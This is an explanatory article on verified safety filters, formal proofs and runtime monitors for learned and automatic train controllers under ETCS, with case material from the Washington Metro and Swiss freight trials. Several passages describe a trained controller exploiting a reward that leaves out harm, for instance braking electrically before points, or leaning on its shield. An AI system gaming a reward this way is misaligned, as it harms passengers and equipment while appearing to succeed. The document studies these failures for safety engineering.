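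During acceleration the distance left shrinks while the stopping distance grows. In a full interval the train covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it must still be able to stop. The envelope therefore permits acceleration only if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

If the next decision comes sooner than T, the train needs less distance, so the condition covers that case too.

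The rest of the proof is by induction. The invariant holds at the start, and each permitted command preserves it, so it holds after any number of decisions, whatever the controller's reasons for accelerating. Since v²/2B is never negative, e − p stays above zero. Braking is always permitted, so the controller always has at least one safe command.

Researchers write such statements in differential dynamic logic, which handles programs and equations of motion together:

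assumptions and e − p > v²/2B → [(control; motion)*] e − p > 0

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A program called KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof. Because the proof keeps A, B and T as symbols, it applies to every train for which they are positive.

### The conditions with numbers

Take a train at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 0.7 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. It needs 643 metres to stop and 669 metres to be allowed to accelerate. The same formula works for commands in between if the chosen acceleration replaces A:

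| Command for the next half second | Distance left must exceed |
|---|---|
| Full traction (0.5 m/s²) | 669 m |
| Coasting | 658 m |
| Gentle braking (0.3 m/s²) | 651 m |
| Full braking (0.7 m/s²) | 643 m |

The 26-metre difference between the first and last rows allows for half a second of full traction by an untrusted controller. The train covers 15 of those metres before the next decision. Nearly all the rest is extra stopping distance, because the train is then 0.25 m/s faster. If the filter checked only the invariant, it would allow full traction with 644 metres left. Half a second later the train would have 629 metres left and need 654, and no later command could prevent an overrun.

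### Finding the conditions automatically

Engineers can usually write down a train's equations and possible commands, but working out the conditions under which each command is safe is harder. Kabra and colleagues built CESAR to work out those conditions. It takes as input a model with blanks for the invariant and the conditions for each command.

CESAR treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the train's commands and the other decides how long each interval lasts, up to T, and tries to get the train past e. The best possible invariant is the set of states from which the first player can always win.

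The game can go on forever, so CESAR can't solve it by working through the rounds. Instead, it restricts the first player to braking. Any state that is safe under this restriction is also safe without it. Braking repeatedly is the same as braking continuously, so the rounds can be treated as one, and the equation of motion gives e − p > v²/2B. CESAR then finds the states from which one interval of acceleration ends inside the invariant, which gives the second condition.

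Safety alone is a weak requirement, since an envelope that permits only braking meets it. Kabra and colleagues therefore look for the most permissive safe conditions. They rank one envelope above another if it covers more starting states, or if it covers the same states and permits more commands in them. The optimal envelope is the one that would lose its safety guarantee if any state or command were added.

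Restricting the player to braking does not exclude any state from which the train could be saved. To show this, the proof compares two copies of the train, one that only brakes and one that can follow any commands. The braking copy never gets further along the track than the other, so if braking can't save the train, no other commands can. In the example, no controller can save a train travelling at 30 m/s with 640 metres left.

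CESAR found the train's conditions in 14 seconds on a laptop, and KeYmaera X checked them in nine. Seven other problems, including a robot in a corridor and a parachutist, took 20 to 49 seconds each. KeYmaera X proved all eight solutions safe, and six were also optimal, although the team did the optimality tests by hand. The algebra requires rapidly more computation as models grow, which limits how realistic a model CESAR can handle.

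Permissiveness matters for a learned controller because every unnecessary override delays the train or makes the ride less comfortable. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields that are as permissive as possible and also limit acceleration and jerk. A shield that limits jerk has to store the last three positions. A comfort limit on jerk that makes the brake build up evenly over two seconds also adds about 30 metres to the example train's stopping distance from 30 m/s. Cano and colleagues divide positions into a finite grid, whereas CESAR's formulas hold for continuous motion.

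### Opponents and arrival

In CESAR's train model, the environment determines only how long each interval lasts. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) allow an active opponent in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, which could represent a disturbance or another vehicle that changes its behaviour. The controller can have a goal to reach as well as a limit to respect.

Their method attaches a formula to every decision point in the game. The formula describes states from which the controller can still win, and a command is permitted if it leads to a state that satisfies the next formula. Further conditions ensure that the controller never runs out of permitted commands. The team proved that a most permissive set of formulas always exists. Their algorithm may find a less permissive set, but a computer can quickly check a controller's commands against it.

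Adding goals matters for trains because a train standing in a tunnel forever satisfies e − p > 0. An envelope that also required arrival could permit a wait of any length, as long as a way to finish the journey remained and the controller eventually took it. This guarantee would differ from the one ETCS provides, and it would require assumptions about traction power and the next authority that a braking proof doesn't need.

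### From ETCS to American freight trains

The train model in CESAR comes from Platzer and Quesel's *European Train Control System* (2009). In the form of ETCS they modelled, a radio centre gives each train an authority that can extend almost to the train ahead. They proved that if the authorities never overlap and every train stays within its own, no two trains can collide. Engineers can therefore verify one train at a time, whatever the number of trains on the line. They have to show separately that the radio centre never issues overlapping authorities.

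The model already separates driving from protection. A speed controller can choose any acceleration the train is capable of, subject to a recommended speed. A protection step then replaces the command with full braking if the distance left has fallen to a value called SB ("start braking") or if an emergency message has arrived. Platzer and Quesel's first version, based on the informal ETCS specification, was unsafe because it did not require SB to account for the train's speed and brakes. They derived the necessary constraints and noted that the specification did not state them.

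In Platzer and Quesel's model, a movement authority can also end in a lower speed limit d instead of a stop. The braking distance is then (v² − d²)/2B, so the example train needs 357 metres to slow from 30 to 20 m/s. They also proved that the train stays safe when disturbances affect its motion and when a standard type of speed regulator drives it.

This model has no slopes, and its brakes act instantly. According to *Case Study*, an online overview of this line of research, a 2017 study added air brakes, but only on flat track. In 2022, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer published a proof for the Federal Railroad Administration's freight train model with all its forces. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* accounts for slopes, curves, rolling and air resistance, and the slow build-up of air brake force.

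They began with a cautious controller that assumes the steepest downhill slope on the railway everywhere. If that slope adds m to the train's acceleration, the condition for free driving becomes

e − p > vT + (A + m)T²/2 + (v + (A + m)T)²/2(B − m)

For the example train on a railway whose steepest slope is 1 in 100, m is 0.098 m/s² and the distance rises from 669 to 778 metres, even on level track.

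The next controller uses the slope at the train's position, plus the most that slope could change before the next decision. That change depends on how far the train travels, which itself depends on the slope. Kabra and colleagues avoid this circularity by first calculating a cautious upper limit on speed from the steepest slope. The refinement applies only to the interval before braking, so its benefit depends on T. For the example train on level track, it saves about 2.5 metres when T is half a second. Freight controllers often keep a decision for ten seconds, in which case it saves up to about 60 metres.

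Air brakes make a larger difference. Suppose a freight train at 20 m/s can brake at 0.2 m/s² immediately, and its air brakes add another 0.3 m/s² that builds up evenly over 20 seconds. The train needs 509 metres to stop. A controller that ignores the air brakes calculates 1,000 metres, so it starts braking 491 metres earlier than necessary. A controller that treats them as acting instantly calculates 400 metres, so the train overruns by 109 metres. The proof splits the motion into cases according to whether the brakes are still building up, and whether the train stops before they finish.

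The team added resistance last. With resistance included, the exact stopping distance involves trigonometric functions, which automated proof methods can't reliably handle, so the team used a polynomial approximation. This approximation is a safe upper limit only while the train still has enough power to accelerate. Otherwise, the controller reverts to the earlier formula.

The safety result comes from the proofs, and the evidence of efficiency from simulation. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023) reports that the train never passed the end of its authority in any scenario checked. It also describes a verified process that turns the proved formulas into running code, which removes one place where a programmer could introduce a mistake.

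### Envelopes that widen with experience

A fixed envelope must allow for the worst brakes and slopes possible. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the envelope widen as measurements rule out the worst cases. They prove the safety conditions once, using symbols for the unknown quantities, and a separate program updates the limits on those quantities during the journey.

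In one of their models, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command, θ is the train's response to it and φ is a constant disturbance. The shield uses the lowest plausible θ and the highest plausible φ. In an invented example, the command is to brake at 0.7 m/s². If θ could be as low as 0.8 and φ as high as 0.05 m/s², the shield calculates with a braking rate of only 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.51 m/s², and a stop from 30 m/s takes 882 metres. If measurements raise the lower limit on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper limit on φ to 0.02 m/s², the distance falls to 698 metres.

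In another model, the slope is unknown, but the shield has limits on how steep it can be and how fast it can change along the track. A measurement therefore gives information about the slope nearby, but less with every metre. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise but includes older ones from further away.

Each estimate has a small chance of being wrong, so the shield's designers set a safety budget, the total probability of failure they accept. Every estimate uses part of it. Once the budget is used up, the shield makes no more statistical updates, but the limits already established stay in force. Feng and colleagues proved that with a budget of ε, the train stays within its limit for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. The program that decides when to make an estimate must not see the measured values first, because it could then keep the favourable values and discard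 the rest.

The experiments test the slope model on simulated trains. The train starts 1,000 metres from a station at 30 m/s and chooses once a second between accelerating and braking at 4 m/s². It has to stop in the last 100 metres before the station. It scores 10 points for success and loses 10 for overrunning and 0.05 for each step. In the first experiment, called Sisyphean Train, the track is always the same and the slope can cancel up to 3 of the 4 m/s² of braking. A shield that learns nothing must therefore allow 450 metres for a stop from 30 m/s. If measurements showed that the slope took away no more than 1 m/s², 150 metres would be enough.

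In the second experiment, Versatile Train, the track changes on every run. One version has quickly changing slopes and precise sensors, and the other has slowly changing slopes and noisy sensors. Training lasted 80,000 steps for Sisyphean Train and 400,000 for each version of Versatile Train. The budget was 1 in 1,000 for the whole of the first experiment and 1 in 10 million per run for the second. The figures are averages over three repetitions. A crash means the train overran the station.

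| Experiment | Shield | Score after training | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | None | 8.3 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| | Fixed | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Adaptive | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Versatile Train, precise sensors | None | 10.0 | 102.7 | 0 |
| | Fixed | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Adaptive | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Versatile Train, noisy sensors | None | 9.5 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| | Fixed | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
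| | Adaptive | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed shield prevented every crash but lowered the score considerably. The adaptive shield recovered just over half of that loss in the first experiment, and about 80% and 90% in the two versions of the second experiment.

The controller in Versatile Train also learned when to use its budget. With noisy sensors, an estimate from a single measurement would need a margin of about 5.2 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, to be wrong only once in 10 million times. Averaging 25 measurements cuts the margin to about 1 m/s². So with noisy sensors, a fixed rule that used new measurements at every step scored only 6.4, while one that waited 20 steps scored 8.7. With precise sensors, the every-step rule scored 9.6 and the 20-step rule 8.5. The learned rule scored 9.1 with both kinds of sensor.

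Feng and colleagues also tried larger budgets. With noisy sensors and a budget of 1 in 10 per run, the trains crashed 124 times on average during training. This is consistent with the theorem, because training included at least 4,000 runs, so at most about 3% of them ended in a crash, and the budget allowed 10%. The strength of such a guarantee depends on its budget. With a budget of 1 in 10 million per run, a network with 1,000 runs a day could average one failure every 27 years and stay within it.

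The simulated tracks satisfied the shield's assumptions by design, and the trains braked about three times as hard as British trains can, so the absence of crashes is better evidence for the mathematics than for any railway application. The slope model should carry over best, because the slope at a given place stays the same. Learning the brake response is riskier, because the model treats θ and φ as constant, while brake measurements taken on dry rails reveal little about braking on wet leaves a kilometre further on. An adaptive shield on a real train would therefore belong inside the fixed ETCS limits, where a wrong estimate leads to an intervention rather than an overrun.

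The train rewards include no penalty for shield overrides, so the controller may also come to depend on its shield, as Zhao's controller did with a plain shield.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof about the model applies to a real train only as far as the train behaves like the model. Suppose the example train starts braking with 643 metres left, but its brakes deliver 0.6 m/s² instead of the 0.7 m/s² assumed for B. It passes the end of its authority at 41 km/h and stops 107 metres beyond it, even though every step of the proof is correct.

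If a train's computer places it 55 metres behind its true position, the train can stop up to 55 metres past the point where it must stop. Engineers can account for this error in the proof by subtracting its assumed maximum from the distance left, as ETCS does in its own calculation, but the proof does not cover an error larger than that maximum.

The software can also differ from the model. A programmer may mix up units, and computers round numbers that the proof treats as exact. Timing is easy to overlook. If a busy processor occasionally takes two seconds between decisions instead of half a second, the train needs 747 metres of track ahead to accelerate safely, but a filter set for half a second would let it accelerate with only 669 metres.

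A runtime monitor can catch some of these problems while the train is moving. ModelPlex, a tool that works with KeYmaera X, derives monitors from proved models. A controller monitor is a safety filter that applies the proved conditions to each command.

A model monitor checks whether the train's motion between two successive measurements is consistent with the model's equations. If the example train brakes fully from 30 m/s, its speed after half a second should be 29.65 m/s. If the brakes deliver only 0.5 m/s², its speed would be 29.75 m/s. Sensor noise could easily hide a difference of 0.1 m/s, but after five seconds the difference has grown to 1 m/s.

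Detecting a mismatch doesn't always help. If it reveals weak brakes during ordinary braking, well before the train reaches its limit, the train can slow down and keep a larger margin from then on. During an emergency stop at the limit, the train is already braking as hard as it can. The check can't detect a constant position error, because the distance between two measurements is correct even when both positions are out by the same 55 metres. Detecting that error requires an independent reference, such as the next balise.

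Bu, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System*, proposed doing more of the checking while trains are running. They were helping to verify the protection system for a Chinese urban railway, in which authorities, speeds and braking points changed every 500 milliseconds. They judged a complete proof in advance too difficult because the calculations were complex and many inputs were known only during operation. Their method would check whether each new set of values could lead to selected dangerous scenarios, such as a collision, before the next set arrived. This can catch a wrong calculation that no one anticipated, but each check covers only the current values and the chosen scenarios.

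### The proved condition and the EBI limit

The condition for acceleration has the same structure as the ETCS emergency brake intervention (EBI) limit. Both add the distance the train covers before it brakes to the distance it then needs to stop. The example in the account of ETCS braking had a true speed of up to 165 km/h, a brake build-up time of 3.5 seconds and a safe deceleration of 0.77 m/s². With these values for v, T and B, and with A set to zero, the condition gives about 1,520 metres, the same as the EBI limit calculated there. Setting A to 0.3 m/s² adds about 65 metres, as it does in ETCS.

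| Quantity | In the proved condition | In the EBI calculation |
|---|---|---|
| T | Longest time between decisions | Mainly the brake build-up time |
| A | The most the train can accelerate | The measured acceleration, or zero if the train is slowing |
| B | One constant braking rate | A rate that varies with speed and slope, after correction factors |
| v and p | Exact values | Measured values plus the largest assumed error |

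The match shows that the EBI limit rests on sound reasoning, but it does not prove that ETCS is safe. Platzer and Quesel verified a much simpler model than the current ETCS calculation, which accounts for changing slopes, multiple targets and national values. ETCS also uses the train's present acceleration, whereas the proof uses the maximum. If a controller applies full power just after ETCS has done its calculation, the ETCS margins therefore have to cover the extra acceleration until the next one.

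The proved condition is probably most useful to railways in the safety filter between a learned controller and ETCS. With a service brake rate of 0.6 m/s² and a decision every half second, it prevents a train travelling at 160 km/h from accelerating at 0.5 m/s² once about 1,690 metres are left. The train reaches this point about 170 metres before the EBI limit. The filter would also need the 23-metre margin that keeps ETCS from intervening when a train is braking steadily.

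## Controller failures that stay within the speed limits

Besides speed and distance, ETCS checks a few kinds of movement. For example, it brakes a train that rolls backwards. It doesn't check how well the controller drives, so a failed controller can do a lot of harm without ETCS intervening. Other equipment or people have to limit that harm. The table lists the main cases for a train with a driver on board (GoA2).

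| Failure | What else can catch it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in a tunnel | Driver, who can drive on manually | Delay; passengers may climb down onto the track |
| Stops short at a platform | Door interlock; driver, who moves the train up | Delay; doors may open beside bare track if the interlock or driver also fails |
| Overruns a platform | Door interlock; driver | Passengers miss their stop |
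| Switches abruptly between traction and braking | Jerk limits in the traction equipment, on trains that have them; driver | Falls, wear |
| Overheats the friction brakes | Temperature sensors, on trains that have them; driver | Damaged wheels, and weaker brakes than ETCS assumes |
| Uses up the air in a freight train's brakes | Valve design; driver | Weaker brakes than ETCS assumes |
| Builds up forces between wagons | Driver | Broken coupling or derailment |
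| Draws too much current | Current limiter on the train; substation circuit breakers | Power cut for every train on the section |
| Crawls | Driver; traffic controllers | Delay to following trains |

The brake failures are the most serious, because the ETCS calculation assumes that the brakes work. A controller that wears out the brakes going down a hill can stay within every limit until the train reaches a point where it must stop and the brakes can't stop it.

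### Missed stops in Washington

Learned controllers have almost no service record, so the evidence has to come from conventional ATO. The Washington Metro has the most detailed figures on missed stops. Soon after it brought ATO back on the Red Line in December 2024, trains began running past the mark at the end of the platform. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which regulates the Metro, had counted 133 of these overruns by late January, 119 of them in automatic mode. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) also found that other trains stopped short, and that some entered stations faster than the 42 mph (68 km/h) permitted for trains that stop there.

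Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* reported that about 38% of the first 217 overruns were by at least three cars, or roughly 70 metres. All of Metrorail had only 144 overruns in 2023, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. The commission concluded that ATO "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations" (quoted in WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive*, 2025), but a month later it allowed ATO on two more lines.

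ATO has run on every line since June 2025. *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025), from the regulator WMSC, counts 538 overruns from January to late October 2025, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024, when operators mostly drove by hand. *Safety & System Readiness Update* (2026), from WMATA, which runs the Metro, gives an average of 7.5 a day, a rate of more than 2,700 a year. WMSC's count works out at 1.8 a day, so the two bodies may be using different periods or definitions.

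Over the same period, no train under ATO passed a red signal. As in the suburban example, a train can run well past the platform mark and still stay within its movement authority. WMATA also credits ATO with cutting the average journey from 25 to 23.5 minutes, which helps explain why it kept the system.

Metro identified two cab buttons, rather than the software, as possible causes of some overruns. One stops ATO and the other cancels the station stop. Metro told operators never to press the button that cancels the stop, and to press the one that stops ATO only if the train had lost its programmed stop or was still going faster than 20 mph at the 150-foot marker. Other remedies applied to only one place or one type of train. WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) describes engineers reprogramming the maximum approach speed for a single platform.

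WMSC's *Union Station Train Operations Inspections* (2025) cites the rule that when a train stops short of the mark, the operator must move it up. The ERTMS Users Group's European requirements give some of this work to ATO, which should edge the train forwards or backwards into place, with the doors shut, at defined locations. After a longer overrun, the train must stand with its doors closed until the driver decides what to do.

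ATO is allowed to command the doors to open only when the train is standing at its stopping point, but it isn't safety-rated and can be wrong about the train's position. A railway therefore needs a separate interlock that detects the platform. Relying on a driver alone is a weaker safeguard. WMSC's *Improper Door Operations* (2025) reports 25 improper door operations in 2024 and 13 in the first five months of 2025, and the causes it lists include staff opening doors when the train was not at the platform.

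### Jerks and hot brakes

Rough driving mainly hurts people who are standing. If a passenger facing forwards is modelled as a rigid block, with a centre of mass one metre above the floor and 12 centimetres behind the toes, sudden braking at about 1.2 m/s² (9.81 × 0.12) tips the block over. Ordinary service braking at 0.6 m/s² doesn't. But if the train is accelerating at 0.8 m/s² and the passenger is leaning into it, switching to ordinary service braking is a change of 1.4 m/s². Most people have time to shift their weight if the change is spread over two or three seconds, but if it comes at once, anyone without a handhold has to take a step or fall.

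The ERTMS Users Group requires ATO to respect jerk limits and to switch between traction and braking as little as possible. These requirements apply to ATO itself, so they don't help when ATO fails. Only a limit built into the traction and brake equipment would still work.

The same switching heats the brakes. Suppose the 200-tonne suburban train repeatedly accelerates to 90 km/h and brakes to 80 on a line with a limit of 100. If it uses only its friction brakes, each cycle turns 13 megajoules of kinetic energy into heat. Four cycles produce more heat than a full stop from 80 km/h, though the train stays at least 10 km/h below the limit. Electric braking would spare the friction brakes, but it may be unavailable.

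Designers can also set a timetable that requires hard acceleration and braking. According to CTV News' *10 takeaways from the Ottawa LRT Inquiry final report*, the inquiry into the city's unreliable light rail line found that the trains needed automatic control with aggressive acceleration and braking to meet the required performance, and that the city's demands as a whole pushed the limits of a light rail vehicle.

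### Freight trains

On most freight trains, a drop in pressure along a pipe applies the brakes, and each wagon supplies the braking force from its own air reservoir. Releasing and reapplying the brakes uses air faster than the locomotive can replace it, so several quick cycles may leave little air, even for an emergency stop. European wagons largely avoid this because their valves release the brake gradually as the reservoir refills. North American brakes release completely as soon as the pressure starts to rise, so how the driver or controller uses them matters much more.

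*Documentation and evaluation of GoA2 freight demonstrator test results* (Köstlbacher, Jacob and Kahl, 2021) reports on tests in which four suppliers' conventional ATO systems drove a loaded freight train between Sion and Sierre in Switzerland. The test drivers took control 110 times, and ETCS applied the emergency brake seven times. Some of the takeovers may have been unrelated to ATO's driving, since the drivers also had to keep out of the way of passenger trains. But the report describes several faults that could not be detected by checking the train's speed against any limit.

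In one case, ATO applied the locomotive's electric brake more strongly than national rules allow. When only the locomotive brakes, the wagons push against it. If the whole train weighs 1,215 tonnes and the locomotive 85, an electric brake force of 150 kilonewtons puts about 140 kilonewtons through the first coupling. That may be harmless on straight track, but when the train curves through a set of points, part of the force acts sideways and can push a wheel off the rail. Drivers know where the points are and brake more gently there.

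ATO has no such information, because its track data don't include points. Köstlbacher and colleagues explain that adding them would make the data relevant to safety, which nobody wanted. They suggest that ATO could instead apply the force limits according to the speed ETCS allows, since many existing rules apply only below a certain speed.

On a run with the locomotive alone, one system applied traction in short bursts, so the speed rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. A freight train behaves like a row of weights joined by springs and dampers, and bursts that coincide with its natural oscillation can make the forces grow. Köstlbacher and colleagues warn that such vibrations could pull the train apart or derail it.

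None of the systems could start properly on a hill. The driver had to release the brakes before ATO would engage, and the train rolled backwards. ETCS supervises rolling back, so it would eventually stop the train. But it wouldn't detect the opposite mistake, pulling away while some wagons still have their brakes on, which makes their wheels slide and wear flat in one spot. ATO can't detect when the last wagon has released its brakes, so the team made it wait 30 seconds before applying traction.

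### Too much power, too little speed

A 200-tonne train accelerating at 0.8 m/s² needs about 4 megawatts at 90 km/h, or roughly 2,700 amperes from a 1,500-volt line. A substation that can supply one such train may not be able to supply three that accelerate at the same time. The ERTMS Users Group requires ATO to plan its speed within current limits and to avoid drawing power in neutral sections, the short gaps between two electrical supplies. If ATO fails to do this, a limiter on the train may cap the current. Otherwise the substation's circuit breaker opens, which also stops trains whose controllers were working correctly.

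A crawling train is not close to any limit, so the protection system treats it as safe. During a software test in November 2025, a Washington train stopped at McPherson Square because its calculated distance to go no longer agreed with the station's. The operator pressed a button to restart ATO, and the train ran the length of the platform at about 5 mph, which takes about 80 seconds. On a busy line, that can be most of the gap between two trains. A traffic controller may not learn of the problem until other trains queue behind the slow one.

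### How training leads to these failures

Conventional controllers can also fail in all of these ways, as the cases in Washington and Switzerland show. Training adds some causes of failure and makes others harder to find.

The simplest failure occurs in a situation that the training runs didn't include. Each Swiss supplier had to adjust its software to the test train, starting with the locomotive alone, and Köstlbacher and colleagues point out that this won't be possible in regular service, where every freight train is different. Even a list of wagons and weights doesn't give the real rolling resistance. An engineer who has to readjust a conventional controller knows which setting to change. A network trained on 50 kinds of train may drive the fifty-first well or badly, and the engineer can't tell which from the network's weights.

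The simulator can also differ from the real train. In a laboratory experiment outside the railway, *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a stabilising controller trained on an accurate model with one trained on a rough approximation. Both did well in simulation, but on the actual hardware the first worked without adjustment and the second was brittle. Differences in delay can cause such problems. If a train's brakes respond 1.5 seconds later than in the simulator, a train that starts braking at 60 km/h travels 25 metres further before they take hold. The controller then has to brake harder than it ever did in training, or overrun.

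A machine can also change after its controller is trained. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) added a fixed offset to the steering of simulated cars driven by trained networks. The best network's average score fell from 181 to −290. The other two had scored badly even before the change, and all the scores varied so much between runs that the exact figures mean little. On a real vehicle following a line, the score fell and then recovered as the network kept learning. A railway could hardly use that remedy, because learning in service would change the controller that engineers had tested.

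Faulty sensor input has a similar effect. In some of the Swiss runs, the position that ATO calculated jumped when the train passed a balise, and the team couldn't explain why. Suppose a train at 50 km/h has 161 metres left and is braking at 0.6 m/s², and its calculated position then jumps forward by 30 metres. A conventional controller raises the braking to 0.74 m/s² and stops 30 metres short, which is wrong but easy to predict. A network that never saw its position jump in training may do the same or may release the brakes.

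The last cause is a reward that leaves out the harm, in which case more training makes the problem worse. For example, a reward might subtract 1 for every kilowatt-hour used and add 1 for every kilowatt-hour returned to the supply. When the 1,215-tonne train slows from 100 to 60 km/h, it loses 83 kWh of kinetic energy. If the locomotive's electric brake could do all the braking and recover 80% of that energy, the controller's reward would rise by 67. The air brakes would recover nothing. Training would therefore teach the controller to use the electric brake as hard as possible, including just before points, where the Swiss drivers had to take over.

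Adding a penalty for coupling forces helps only if the simulator calculates them, which a model of the train as a single mass can't do. The controller also needs inputs related to what the reward penalizes. The urban controller from Sophia University receives six numbers about distance, time and speed, and none about brake temperature or air pressure, so it couldn't learn to use a hot brake less even if the reward penalized overheating. Learning to limit line current is also difficult for a controller that trains alone on an empty simulated line, because it never shares a substation with another train.

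Designers can reduce some of these problems by varying the simulated train from run to run, a technique called domain randomisation. The cost is often a cautious controller that drives no train especially well. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore keeps a conventional controller running and adds the network's output to its command:

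u = u_conventional + u_learned

The conventional part handles the standard vehicle, so the network only has to learn how the real vehicle differs from it. On a train, engineers could also cap the learned part to limit the effect of a failure. With conventional braking of 0.6 m/s² and a cap of 0.06 m/s², a failed network could change the stopping distance from 60 km/h by at most about 26 metres, and the conventional part would correct some of that during the stop.

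### What an intervention costs

Some failures reach a limit, and ETCS then stops the train. The standing passenger in the example tips over at about 1.2 m/s², which is also the nominal emergency deceleration of the example train in the ETCS calculation. An emergency stop on dry rails can therefore make people fall even when everything works. Passengers hear no warning sound beforehand, and when ATO is driving, none sounds in the cab either. The Swiss trials used a freight train, so they can't show how often passengers are injured.

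On slippery rails, hard braking can lock a wheel and wear a flat spot on it before the wheel-slide protection frees it. On a wheel 90 centimetres across, the flat spot strikes the rail about eight times a second at 80 km/h, damaging the track and bearings until somebody takes the train out of service and has the wheel turned on a lathe.

The delay depends on the train. A suburban train that makes an emergency stop from 80 km/h and accelerates again at 0.8 m/s² loses 23 seconds, plus the time it stands still. A freight train that accelerates at 0.1 m/s² takes more than four and a half minutes to get back to 100 km/h.

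Interventions can also repeat. ETCS assumes weaker brakes than the train normally has, so the train usually stops early. On the 10‰ downhill slope of the earlier example, and leaving out measurement error, ETCS commands the emergency brake at 50 km/h with 174 metres left. If the brakes perform as designed, the train stops with 38 metres to spare. A controller whose objective is to get closer to its target may then start again, reach the limit again and trigger another emergency stop. In the Swiss trials, ATO accelerated again after stopping too far from the end of its authority, which is the first half of this loop.

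With a driver on board, the loop breaks after one round because ATO disengages and the driver has to select it again. Without a driver, the loop can continue, because under the ERTMS Users Group's requirements for GoA4, automatic driving starts by itself once certain conditions are met. For example, the safety system must have released the brakes, the doors must be shut and the route data must be valid. The conditions don't include finding out why the train stopped. The group describes its GoA4 requirements as still in development, and a simple addition would be to block any restart after an intervention until a person approves it.

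### Noticing that a controller has failed

The easiest method is to log and count overrides and interventions, and a sudden rise is a good reason to withdraw a controller. In the Swiss trials, however, there were only 7 interventions compared with 110 takeovers by the driver, so a railway that looked only at the ETCS log would have missed most of what the drivers saw. Crawling trains produce no overrides. Counting is also slow. A controller that fails on one trip in 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing its first 100 without a fault, and it takes about 3,000 faultless trips to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

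A second program can calculate what a conventional controller would do and raise an alarm when the learned one does something very different. But a good learned controller is supposed to drive differently. In the suburban example, one train holds 85 km/h while another coasts from 90 to 80, and both take 161 seconds. Their commands disagree for more than half the run, although neither controller is doing anything wrong. Comparing where and when each controller would stop the train works better. This catches a late arrival or a missed platform, but not a mistake that both controllers share, such as a wrong position from ETCS or missing information about the points ahead.

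Engineers can also check whether the controller's inputs resemble those in its training runs. The check has to consider combinations of inputs, because a speed of 70 km/h and a distance of 200 metres to the platform may each be common in training but never have occurred together. It is good at catching a broken sensor or an unfamiliar line, but it can easily miss wet leaves on the rails, because the train's position, speed and time left are all ordinary until it brakes.

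False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. If it wrongly rejects one input in 10,000 and the controller makes 160 decisions per run, 1.6% of runs will have a false alarm, or 16 runs a day on a line with 1,000 daily runs.

Some unfamiliar conditions don't need a sophisticated detector because staff usually know about them in advance. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) lists situations in which Metro's draft plans kept manual driving as the safest mode, including low adhesion in severe weather, work crews on the track, and trains in both directions sharing one track. Relying on manual driving in these situations requires having a driver available.

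None of the three methods measures the harm itself. The harm from several of the failures in the table could be measured with the stopping error at each platform, an accelerometer in the passenger area or a temperature sensor on the brakes. These measurements don't depend on how the controller works, and they would detect a problem that nobody had thought to put in the reward. They mostly come after the event, so they protect only later passengers.

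### Switching to another controller

Once an alarm goes off, something else has to drive the train, such as a conventional controller kept ready on board, much as in the Simplex architecture. This only works if the switch comes early enough. A train at 60 km/h with 200 metres to the platform mark needs to brake at 0.69 m/s². If the conventional controller is limited to 0.6 m/s², the train will overrun the mark by about 31 metres even under maximum braking. Switching controllers can also cause a jerk.

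The substitute has to be good, which isn't guaranteed. With the full train, the new ATO systems in Switzerland missed their stopping points by 46 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 110 metres. Köstlbacher and colleagues report an average of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5 for the locomotive's older automatic speed control, AFB. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the driver chooses the speed that AFB holds, and the ATO units themselves reported where they had stopped. Still, the older system was far more consistent and would be a sensible fallback to keep for a learned controller.

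At GoA2, the other fallback is the driver, who can brake gently before points, move up to a platform mark or take the train out of a tunnel without knowing why the controller failed. The ERTMS Users Group makes manual driving after an ATO failure mandatory at this grade, and ATO may hand over while the train is moving. If nobody acknowledges a planned handover, the train brakes until someone responds or it stops.

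But drivers who mainly watch react more slowly. Köstlbacher and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, in which drivers on two-hour trips took longer to react to an event requiring immediate braking when the speed control was automatic than when they drove themselves. With automatic speed control, their fatigue also grew faster than at GoA3. WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement events* (2026) describes a handover that went wrong near Union Station in March 2025, when an operator switched from ATO to manual without permission and moved the train without speed commands.

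On a train without a driver, manual driving after a failure becomes optional, and ATO has to stop the train as soon as automatic driving is about to disengage. In degraded situations, the train should continue to the next safe location if it can, and otherwise stop where it is and wait for instructions. It can continue only if something on board can still drive it, so a train whose only speed controller has failed stops where it is, even in a tunnel.

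### AutomatedTrain

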